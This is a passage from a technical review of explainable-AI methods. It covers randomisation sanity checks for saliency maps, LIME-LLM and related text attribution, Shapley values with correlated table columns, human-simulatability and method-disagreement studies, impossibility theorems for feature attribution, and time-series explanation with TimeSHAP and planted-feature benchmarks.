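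Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. It adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After several stages of randomisation, its map still showed the outline of a bird. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept them. The multiplication explains this result. The background of a handwritten digit consists of zeros, so with a black baseline its scores are zero whatever the gradients are, and the digit's shape appears in the map even if the gradients are random.

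An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Judging these maps by eye is unreliable because people expect an explanation of "bird" to look like a bird, and any method that traces outlines will satisfy them.

All the methods in these experiments needed gradients. Occlusion computes its scores from the model's outputs, so it can't be insensitive to the model in the same way. But a randomised network could still respond most strongly to the main object in a picture, and its occlusion map might then look just as convincing.

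### Replies to the test

Critics accepted that an explanation should depend on the model but questioned whether the test measures this. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the results. When a picture contains only a digit, the correct map highlights the digit for a trained network and might also do so for one with random weights. They designed tasks in which the two correct maps should differ. For one task, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

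This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But for an ordinary photograph of one object, the method's map may still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also made their case with example maps, which readers again have to judge by eye.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified a problem with the way the test compares maps. One common measure of similarity, SSIM, includes the factor

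$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as a pass. Noisy methods therefore do well on the test even if they explain nothing, and plain gradients are noisy.

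Binder and colleagues also noted that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can, so a faithful map should not highlight the grass before or after randomisation. This argument applies only while some trained layers remain, so it can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer.

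Their most awkward finding was that guided backpropagation beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on an occlusion test, which checks whether covering the highlighted regions changes the output. The two results are compatible because covering the main object lowers most classifiers' scores, so a map that traced the object's outline could do well on the test without depending on the particular network.

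Other researchers changed the methods or the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computed maps from the gradients of all the labels, with the labels competing for each pixel. Two methods then passed. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposed averaging out the noise, or measuring how much more complex a map becomes after full randomisation instead of how similar it is to the original.

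By 2026 researchers were using the test to detect faults rather than to rank methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative, and *Hidden Monotonicity* uses it only alongside other measures. Its results also vary with the model. Integrated Gradients did fairly well in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which randomised all the weights of a weather-forecasting network at once. SmoothGrad's maps had changed substantially in the shuffled-label test of 2018, but the method partly failed the weight test on a crop-disease classifier in *FedXCrop* (2026).

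In that experiment, on 40 images of apple leaves, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original maps after the top two blocks of the network were randomised, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. Yet SmoothGrad's maps pointed at diseased spots more often. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to about 0.3 once earlier layers were also randomised, which fits the argument that the lower layers preserve part of a map. A good localisation score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, because some of the map came from the structure of the image, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

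### Work on text at the same time

Model-agnostic methods were applied to text early on, which does not fit the idea that explanation began with images and spread from there. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on text in their first paper, and their clearest example of a hidden fault was a text classifier that relied on message headers. In the same year, Li and colleagues deleted words from film reviews to explain sentiment models.

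Language researchers also had their own methods. Some studied attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each token when it processes another. Others trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal activations. Both methods need white-box access. Researchers often displayed attention weights as coloured text, but neither method produces a picture that a person can check against the object in a photograph.

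Vision and language had separate literatures, as Hase and Shen observed, which helps explain why this work is easy to overlook. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) applied the randomisation tests to text three years after the original paper and found that the conclusions about images did not transfer directly. The separation of the literatures cannot have caused the concentration on images, because it could equally have sustained a concentration on text. It may have made the concentration look greater than it was to people who read mainly about vision, where explanation mostly meant explaining classifiers, as *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) noted.

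### Causes that also fit the move to language models

The success of image classifiers is a better explanation for the attention they attracted than the ease of checking results on images. If easy checking had been the main reason, researchers should have stayed with image classifiers, but research on model internals shifted to language models and gave up several of the advantages of images. The stated motive was much the same both times. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) begins with the remarkable performance of language models and the need to understand their mechanisms, much as Zeiler and Fergus had begun with ImageNet.

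The availability of shared models is also an explanation consistent with both periods. Korznikov and colleagues used two openly available models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia, a family of models whose developers also published the weights from before training.

The advantage of continuous values partly carries over, since a language model's internal activations are continuous even though words are not. The single score also partly carries over, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, though a long answer involves many such probabilities. The answer key does not carry over, because nobody can mark the correct features inside a language model. Korznikov and colleagues had to create artificial data with known features to look for.

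When researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, they still tended to trust explanations that looked right, and comparisons with randomised networks again exposed the problem. Two papers made such comparisons using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features, which researchers hope will correspond to recognisable concepts. A language model describes each feature in words, and a score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Heap and colleagues found that these scores were often similar for trained models and for copies with random weights, although the features in the random copies tended to respond to just one or a few tokens. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of the autoencoder itself at or near random values, and the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

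The best-supported causes are therefore the success of a type of model and the availability of shared copies. The single score, the pixels and the boxes better explain why so many explanations of image classifiers were heat maps for one label. Success and availability arrived together both times, so their effects are hard to separate. Joseph and colleagues built Prisma because vision researchers by then had very capable models but little shared software, which is one sign that availability matters in its own right.

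## How well do these methods work on text and tables?

For text and table classifiers, as for image classifiers, it is clear which output number to explain. Removing part of the input is difficult, because altering a sentence or a table row often produces something unlike anything in the training data. There is some evidence that the explanations help people predict what a table model will do, but almost none that they help with text models.

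### Deleted words

LIME deletes words at random, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that a classifier trained on natural sentences gives unreliable scores for fragments. The problem is worst when the label depends on grammar, as in CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists judged acceptable or unacceptable. If a sentence is already ungrammatical, deleting more words usually leaves it ungrammatical, so the shortened copies give little evidence about which word caused the fault.

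Meaning also depends on combinations of words, such as "not good", which a linear surrogate cannot capture. Some researchers therefore delete whole phrases, or use a sentence's grammatical structure to decide which words to remove together. These approaches keep some combinations together but still leave gaps in the text. The LLiMe method avoids the gaps by having a language model paraphrase the sentence. Mihaila and colleagues object that a paraphrase can change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the score.

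### Correlated columns

Tables pose a different problem because a column always has some value. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) points out that one can blank out a word but not a person's age. Methods usually replace the value with one from another record, which can create an impossible person, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

There are two common ways to define the model's score when only the columns in a set $S$ are known:

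$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values and $\bar S$ is the set of missing columns. The marginal version fills the missing columns from other records regardless of the known values, while the conditional version averages only over records that match those values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two are sure to agree only when the columns are independent of one another.

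A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose a table has two columns, "employed" and "receives a salary", which are always both 1 or both 0, each for half the people. The model's output is simply the "employed" column. For a person with 1 in both columns, the scores are:

| Known columns | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Employed" only | 1 | 1 |
| "Receives a salary" only | 0.5 | 1 |
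| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of "employed"** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Shapley value of "receives a salary"** | 0 | 0.25 |

The marginal version correctly gives no credit to the column the model ignores, but only by running the model on employed people without salaries, who do not exist in the data. The conditional version uses only realistic records but gives the ignored column half the credit. An auditor who wants to know which columns the model uses needs the marginal version, because the conditional version measures how much each column helps someone guess the model's output.

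The conditional version also requires estimating how the columns depend on one another. In one of their methods, Hase and Bansal trained a separate regression model to predict a missing column from the others, then averaged the classifier's output over the predicted values. The explanation then depends partly on the quality of that regression.

Correlated columns also make rankings unstable. If two columns carry the same information, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying on the first column and the other on the second. The ranking must then change between runs, be wrong about one of the models, or leave the two columns tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general proof of this, checked in the language Lean. It proposes averaging the attributions over many trained models, which gives correlated columns similar credit but no longer ranks them against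 each other.

### How LIME-LLM rewrites a sentence

LIME-LLM replaces LIME's deletions with fluent rewrites. To explain a classifier's label for one text, it proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a mask, which is a list of the words to keep and the words to replace. One mask may cover several words.
2. Have a language model fill the masked positions and leave every other word as it was. Each mask produces exactly one rewrite.
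3. Score and weight the rewrites and fit a linear model to them, as in LIME. The weight is the average of a measure of shared words and a measure of similar meaning.

Mihaila and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each text 20 times. They told it to use words that would keep the classifier's label in half of the rewrites and words that would change the label in the other half. In the second half, they also forbade synonyms for important words, because a language model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor", which would not change the label.

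Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on classifiers built from BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text. The test set had 150 correctly classified texts, 50 each from SST-2 (film-review sentences), HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (linguistically unacceptable sentences). The researchers measured how well each method's scores matched the words that human annotators had marked as justifying each label.

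Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients (white-box) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

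LIME-LLM's scores are 34% to 135% higher than LIME's, but the larger gains come from LIME's unusually low scores. Its gain over SHAP, which also deletes words, is 10% to 29%. On two of the collections, LIME scored so far below chance that its rankings would have beaten LIME-LLM if reversed, scoring 0.664 on the hateful posts and 0.745 on acceptability. This suggests that LIME's rankings in this comparison were informative but in the wrong order, so the percentage gains over LIME are a poor guide to how much fluent rewriting helps.

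The advantage over Integrated Gradients is also fragile. When Mihaila and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM's scores fell to 0.578 on film reviews and 0.550 on hateful posts, below Integrated Gradients on both. Integrated Gradients also did better on those two collections by a second measure, PR-AUC, which gives more weight to whether the highest-scoring words are marked ones. It scored 0.483 to LIME-LLM's 0.425 on film reviews and 0.491 to 0.485 on hateful posts. With 50 short texts per collection, small differences like the last one could easily be due to chance.

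### What the rewrites explain

Matching human annotations is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the classifier. If a classifier relied on stray punctuation, a faithful explanation would highlight it and score lower, because no annotator would have marked it. Annotators also disagreed, especially about the hateful posts, where their agreement was 0.46 (1 is perfect).

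The second model also changes what a coefficient means. A word's coefficient in LIME estimates the effect of deleting the word, whereas in LIME-LLM it estimates the effect of replacing the word with the language model's substitute. If the substitute for "terrible" is "great", the coefficient will probably be large, and if it is "poor", the coefficient will probably be small, even though the classifier is the same. A word still gets a high score only if the classifier's output changes, so the method does measure something about the classifier. But the score also depends on which substitutes the language model generates, which helps explain why the results changed with GPT-4.1.

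The language model may also bring in human ideas about which words matter. LIME-LLM's masks favour words likely to be important, such as strong sentiment words, particularly in rewrites meant to change the label. Mihaila and colleagues also tuned the prompt's task descriptions on separate examples, using marks that Claude produced for two of the three collections. These choices make the explanations more likely to highlight the words a person would highlight, which is what the test measures. A fairer test of faithfulness would be to plant a known flaw in a classifier, such as reliance on an irrelevant word, and check whether the method finds it.

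LIME-LLM took about 58 minutes to explain the 150 texts, or 23 seconds each, while LLiMe took 11 hours. LLiMe also failed to explain 86% of the hateful posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases. Mihaila and colleagues have not tried LIME-LLM on long documents.

### Explanations without new perturbations

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) avoids perturbing the text when it explains a prediction. It first runs LIME or SHAP on about 400 sentences per label, then trains a small network to predict each word's score from the classifier's internal representations of the word and the whole sentence. Explaining a new sentence then takes one run of the classifier and one of the small network. PLEX is a white-box method because it uses those internal representations, even though it learns from the scores of model-agnostic methods.

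PLEX took 0.52 seconds to explain a short sentence, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with 256 altered copies of the sentence. Preparing PLEX with LIME takes about seven hours per task, so at these speeds it saves time only after roughly 4,900 explanations.

Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that PLEX has more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but the figure depends on how agreement is measured. In the emotion task, PLEX and LIME ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%. Removing the words that PLEX ranked highest reduced the classifiers' accuracy about as much as removing those that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, which is better evidence than agreement alone. But PLEX learns from scores based on broken sentences, so it is likely to reproduce the errors in those scores.

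### Do the scores help people predict a model?

A more direct test is whether people who see explanations get better at predicting a model's output. Earlier experiments often showed people an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess. That makes the task too easy, since a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal designed two tests to avoid this problem.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal balanced this test so that the model was wrong half the time, so people could not succeed by giving the true answer. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, then predicted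 the model's output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Half the alterations changed the model's prediction.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. One model classified the sentiment of film reviews, and the other used a table of personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, participants answered correctly about 63% of the time on text and 71% on tables. The next table gives the change in accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

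| Explanation | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Anchor: a rule that usually guarantees the same prediction | +1.7 (± 9.4) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |
| Prototype: the most similar known example | +3.7 (± 9.7) | +1.7 (± 10.1) |
| Decision boundary: step-by-step edits that change the prediction | −1.9 (± 13.3) | +5.3 (± 10.1) |
| All four combined | +3.8 (± 11.1) | +0.3 (± 10.3) |

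Only LIME on tables produced a clear improvement. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes improved accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (± 8.6). Those are two significant results out of 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The study also doesn't establish that LIME helps more with tables than with text. The difference is about 10 points (± 13), if the two estimates are independent. The study is weak evidence that LIME helps with tables, and it leaves open whether any of the methods help with text.

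One film review shows how LIME can fail on text. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but classified it as negative after "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were changed to "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME gave each of the three original words a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. That explanation gave readers little reason to expect the three changes to reverse the prediction. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

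Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether people answered correctly, so collecting ratings is a poor substitute for testing an explanation. For text, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear improvement.

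Later researchers have often replaced the human participants with models, which are cheaper. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains two copies of a model to imitate the original, one with explanations and one without, and takes the difference in accuracy as the explanations' value. This measures whether explanations contain usable information, but a network may be able to use information that a person can't. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) identifies another weakness of using large language models as stand-ins, which is that they can predict the output without using the explanations. A language model that understands film reviews, for example, can often guess a sentiment classifier's output from the review alone. These automated tests do not settle whether the explanations help people, so the small study from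 2020 remains important evidence.

### The disagreement problem

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about whether the methods chose the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. They did not expect the scores to match, because the scales differ. One data scientist described a loan refusal for which one method counted a bankruptcy in favour of the refusal and another counted it against.

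Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

If one method's top three features are income, age and debt, and another's are income, debt and postcode, the agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement is stricter because it counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

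"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on two tables, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on a table with seven columns describing criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the columns for some defendants. On the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

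Krishna and colleagues concluded that disagreement was worse for text than for tables and might grow with the number of features. Part of this difference arises because selections from a small set of features overlap more by chance. For tables, they compared the top five of seven columns, and two random selections of five would share about 71% of their features. The news texts averaged about 44 words, and two random selections of 11 words would share only 25%. The low agreement on text is still a practical problem, because someone who reads only the top few words will get a different account from each method. But it does not show that the methods are less accurate on text.

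On images, by contrast, the two model-agnostic methods, LIME and SHAP, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole regions of a photograph. Two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. How much the methods disagree therefore depends heavily on the units they score, so close agreement between LIME and SHAP on photographs is no reason to expect it on text.

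In a separate survey of 25 people from universities and companies, Krishna and colleagues showed participants conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. When asked about their daily work, 12 of 14 people (86%) described an arbitrary rule or no way of resolving disagreements. This suggests a problem, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

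One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to make agreement part of the model's training objective, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. This may help if it produces a simpler model, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a method has failed, because some methods measure different things.

### An impossibility result

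Disagreement between methods would matter less if users knew that one of them could answer their question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee correct answers to some of the most common questions, such as whether raising a feature would raise the model's score, or whether the model is sensitive to the feature at all.

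The theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's score minus its average score over a set of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not LIME or plain gradients.

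A loan model that uses only income shows why these properties cause problems. With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant scores 0.6 and the average is 0.5, income gets +0.1, whether a small raise would increase the score, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to tables with many columns, because income must still get the same attribution when the model ignores the other columns.

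In general, Bilodeau and colleagues fix how a model behaves near one input and then adjust its behaviour far away until the attribution takes any value they like. Two models can then have the same attribution and opposite behaviour near the input. Suppose a user tries to tell the two behaviours apart from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second, and both are for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

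$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1,$$

which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem applies when the feature can vary around the input, some of the baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the family of possible models is flexible enough to change direction at points away from the input. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition. Linear models do not, and for them the attributions are correct. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the family, but the attributions may still be correct for a particular trained model.

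Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then compared the attributions with the networks' actual responses to changed inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images, perhaps because networks trained on these tables are simpler. One would expect the reverse, since the field developed many of its best-known methods on images, although the image tests scored individual pixels, which are hard to explain.

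LIME, gradients and counterfactual explanations also have limits. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs, beyond what the prediction itself reveals. They proved that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. For example, an arbitrarily complex bank model could accept an applicant with an income of £45,000 but refuse her at £46,000. These explanations become informative when the user also knows that the model is simple, for example that the tree is shallow or that the score cannot change abruptly. A company could therefore make its explanations more useful by also publishing limits on the model's complexity.

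### Narrower questions

These results don't rule out using a score for a purpose it is known to serve. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient correctly identifies whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Shapley values correctly divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, but they should not be read as forecasts of what changing a feature would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this mistake by treating eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

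*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics such as an average or a p-value, which summarise something complicated and are useful only to people who know what they measure. By this standard, counterfactuals do well because it is clear which question they answer, while attributions do badly because "importance" has no agreed meaning. Mathematicians proposed several definitions of what a computer can calculate, and these turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they had captured the idea. Definitions of importance give conflicting results, so they cannot all have captured the same idea.

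Some researchers are trying to build a better definition of feature attribution. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness but keeps linearity. It starts from very simple functions whose explanation is obvious, then combines them to explain more complex models. The impossibility theorem assumes both properties, so it does not apply to such a method, but that alone does not make the scores useful.

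Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead stating the question precisely and querying the model until the answer is clear. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the input does. By their formula, five random queries are enough to detect such an effect in one feature with over 90% probability. Ten features that change together require roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

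Attributions are therefore still useful for deciding what to test. Günther and colleagues consider uninformative explanations less of a problem in debugging than in legal or safety-critical decisions, where people expect the explanation to be reliable. When LIME highlighted message headers in the newsgroup classifier, for example, nobody had to trust the scores, because anyone with access to the classifier could delete the headers and measure its accuracy again.

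## What changes when the data are a time series or a recording?

A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as a freezer's temperature every minute, a patient's vital signs overnight, or a customer's bank transactions. A sound recording is also a time series, with thousands of measurements per second. Models of such data often return one label or risk score, so the output to explain is obvious, as with an image classifier. It is harder to decide what counts as a part of the input and what should replace a removed part.

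Suppose an alarm model takes a freezer's last 60 readings, one per minute, and outputs 1 if any reading is above −10 °C and 0 otherwise. The freezer normally runs at −18 °C, but all 60 readings are −5 °C, so the output is 1. Replacing one reading with −18 °C changes nothing, because the other 59 are still above −10 °C. Leave-one-out therefore gives every reading a score of 0, and Shapley values give each reading 1/60. Replacing all 60 readings with −18 °C changes the output from 1 to 0, so a method that treats the hour as one part finds the cause. But if the analyst replaces the readings with zeros, the alarm stays on, because 0 °C is a real temperature above the threshold, and this makes the hour seem not to matter.

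A heat map is also harder to check over a waveform than over a photograph. In *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) note that researchers adapted most methods for time series from work on images and text, and that even specialists may struggle to interpret the parts of a signal that a method highlights. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) give an example from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Two points in one heartbeat had the same height but belonged to different waves with different medical meanings, so a high score for a single point is of little use to a cardiologist.

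### TimeSHAP

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network used to find stolen bank accounts by scoring each transaction in light of the account's history. A recurrent network processes events one at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. Kernel SHAP normally alters only the newest event and leaves that summary unchanged, so the newest event gets all the credit for the score. TimeSHAP alters events throughout the history, so earlier events can get credit too.

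Let $X$ be a table with one row per feature (such as amount or location) and one column per event. Let $B$ be a table of the same size that contains each feature's average value in the training data. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records what to keep, and $D_z$ is the matrix with $z$ on its diagonal. The altered histories are

$$h_{\text{event}}(z)=XD_z+B(I-D_z),\qquad h_{\text{feature}}(z)=D_zX+(I-D_z)B.$$

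The first formula replaces whole events, and the second replaces a feature throughout the history. Kernel SHAP's regression then estimates a Shapley value for each event or each feature.

Long histories make this infeasible, since $n$ events form $2^n$ sets. TimeSHAP therefore groups old events that barely affect the score:

1. Split the history into the newest event and everything before it.
2. Calculate the exact Shapley values of the two blocks, which takes four evaluations of the model.
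3. If the older block's value is below a threshold (0.025 in the fraud study), treat that block as a single part. Otherwise, move the split back by one event and repeat.

Bento and colleagues tested the grouping on 1,000 histories that the model had flagged as fraud, using at most 32,000 altered copies of each.

| | Without grouping | With grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of parts | 138.5 | 14 |
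| Possible sets for the median history | about 7 × 10⁴¹ | 16,384 |
| Histories short enough for an exact calculation | 10% | 58% |
| Variation between runs (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 1.71 | 0.98 |

Grouping makes an exact calculation possible for the median history. Overall, however, the scores still varied a lot between runs, and grouping only reduced the longest history from 2,187 parts to 1,130.

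TimeSHAP can also score a cell, meaning one feature of one event. In the paper's example, 60 events with 10 features make 600 cells. TimeSHAP merges the oldest 53 events, then uses the event and feature scores to pick out two important events and three important features. It scores the six cells where these meet. The remaining cells of each important event and each important feature form their own group, making five groups, and the other recent cells form one more. With the block of old events, that makes 13 parts, which can be combined into 8,192 sets, compared with $2^{600}$ for the individual cells. The shortcut can miss an important cell if other cells in the same event or feature cancel its effect.

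On average, the newest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score and earlier events for 59%. In one history of 286 events, the transaction under review contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account's settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and several transactions followed that change. Fraud analysts recognise this sequence as typical of stolen accounts, so the explanation is plausible. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the high scores for customers' age, because a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older customers more often.

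Many hospital models make a new prediction at every time step. With 1,000 steps and 20 measurements, explaining every prediction can produce 1,000 × 1,000 × 20 = 20 million scores per diagnosis. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that such scores do not combine into an interpretable picture of how a patient's condition develops. Occlusion and similar methods can also let readings taken after a prediction influence its explanation. An adaptation of TimeSHAP in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) avoids this by explaining each prediction only from the steps up to that time.

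### A benchmark with planted features

People can't judge these explanations by eye, so in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues created data in which they knew where the useful information was. Each series had 50 features at 50 time steps, filled with a background signal such as random noise. In most datasets, they added 1 to certain cells in one class and subtracted 1 from them in the other. They made 70 datasets by varying the positions of these cells and the type of background.

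Ismail and colleagues compared ten explanation methods with random scores on four models: two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network (which slides small filters along the time axis) and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Six methods used gradients, and the other four (occlusion, ablation, permutation and sampled Shapley values) needed only the model's outputs. Because a model might not need every planted cell, they also replaced the highest-scoring cells with fresh background values and measured how far the model's accuracy fell.

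The methods usually found the right times but not the right features. When only two of the 50 features carried information at a given time step, a typical map highlighted nearly all 50. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For one recurrent network, removing the highest-scoring cells did little more damage than removing random ones.

When Ismail and colleagues treated each table in the same data as a picture and gave it to an image network, the maps were much better at picking out the planted cells. The maps were also accurate for series with a single feature. A method's success on image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that it will work on series with many features. The mathematical reason for the failure on such series remains unknown.

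Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores times and features separately. Let $R(X)$ be the map that some existing method produces, and let $X^{(t)}$ be the input with every feature at time $t$ set to zero. The importance of time $t$ is the total change in the map:

$$\Delta_t=\sum_{j,s}\bigl|R_{j,s}(X)-R_{j,s}(X^{(t)})\bigr|.$$

For each time step whose score exceeds a threshold, the procedure masks each feature in turn and again measures the change in the map. It then multiplies the time and feature scores to get each cell's final score. For gradient saliency on the temporal convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall (1 is perfect) from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. These gains are modest and require much more computation. A 50 × 50 table needs 50 extra maps to score the time steps, plus another 50 for every time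 step that passes the threshold.

### Does the finding still hold?

Newer benchmarks also show that attributions for time series are often wrong or unstable, but they don't retest whether methods confuse times with features. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, turned silhouettes of artificial birds into series by recording the distance from the centre to each point on the outline. To find the true importance of a wing, they removed it from the drawing, rebuilt the series and recorded the change in the classifier's output. They then compared each method's scores with these changes.

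| Method | Similarity to the true scores (1 is perfect) | Ranking of important steps (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, which hides random stretches | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, which scores windows of time | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, which scores regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| Kernel SHAP, which scores single steps | 0.007 | 0.500 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP did badly because it treats neighbouring steps as independent. That can't be the whole reason, since LIME also altered single steps and came second. The benchmark also defines the correct explanation by a leave-one-out score, the effect of removing one part of the bird. Shapley values are a different quantity, so a Shapley method would lose marks even if it calculated them perfectly. Each series has only one measurement per step, so the benchmark can't test whether methods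 confuse times with features.

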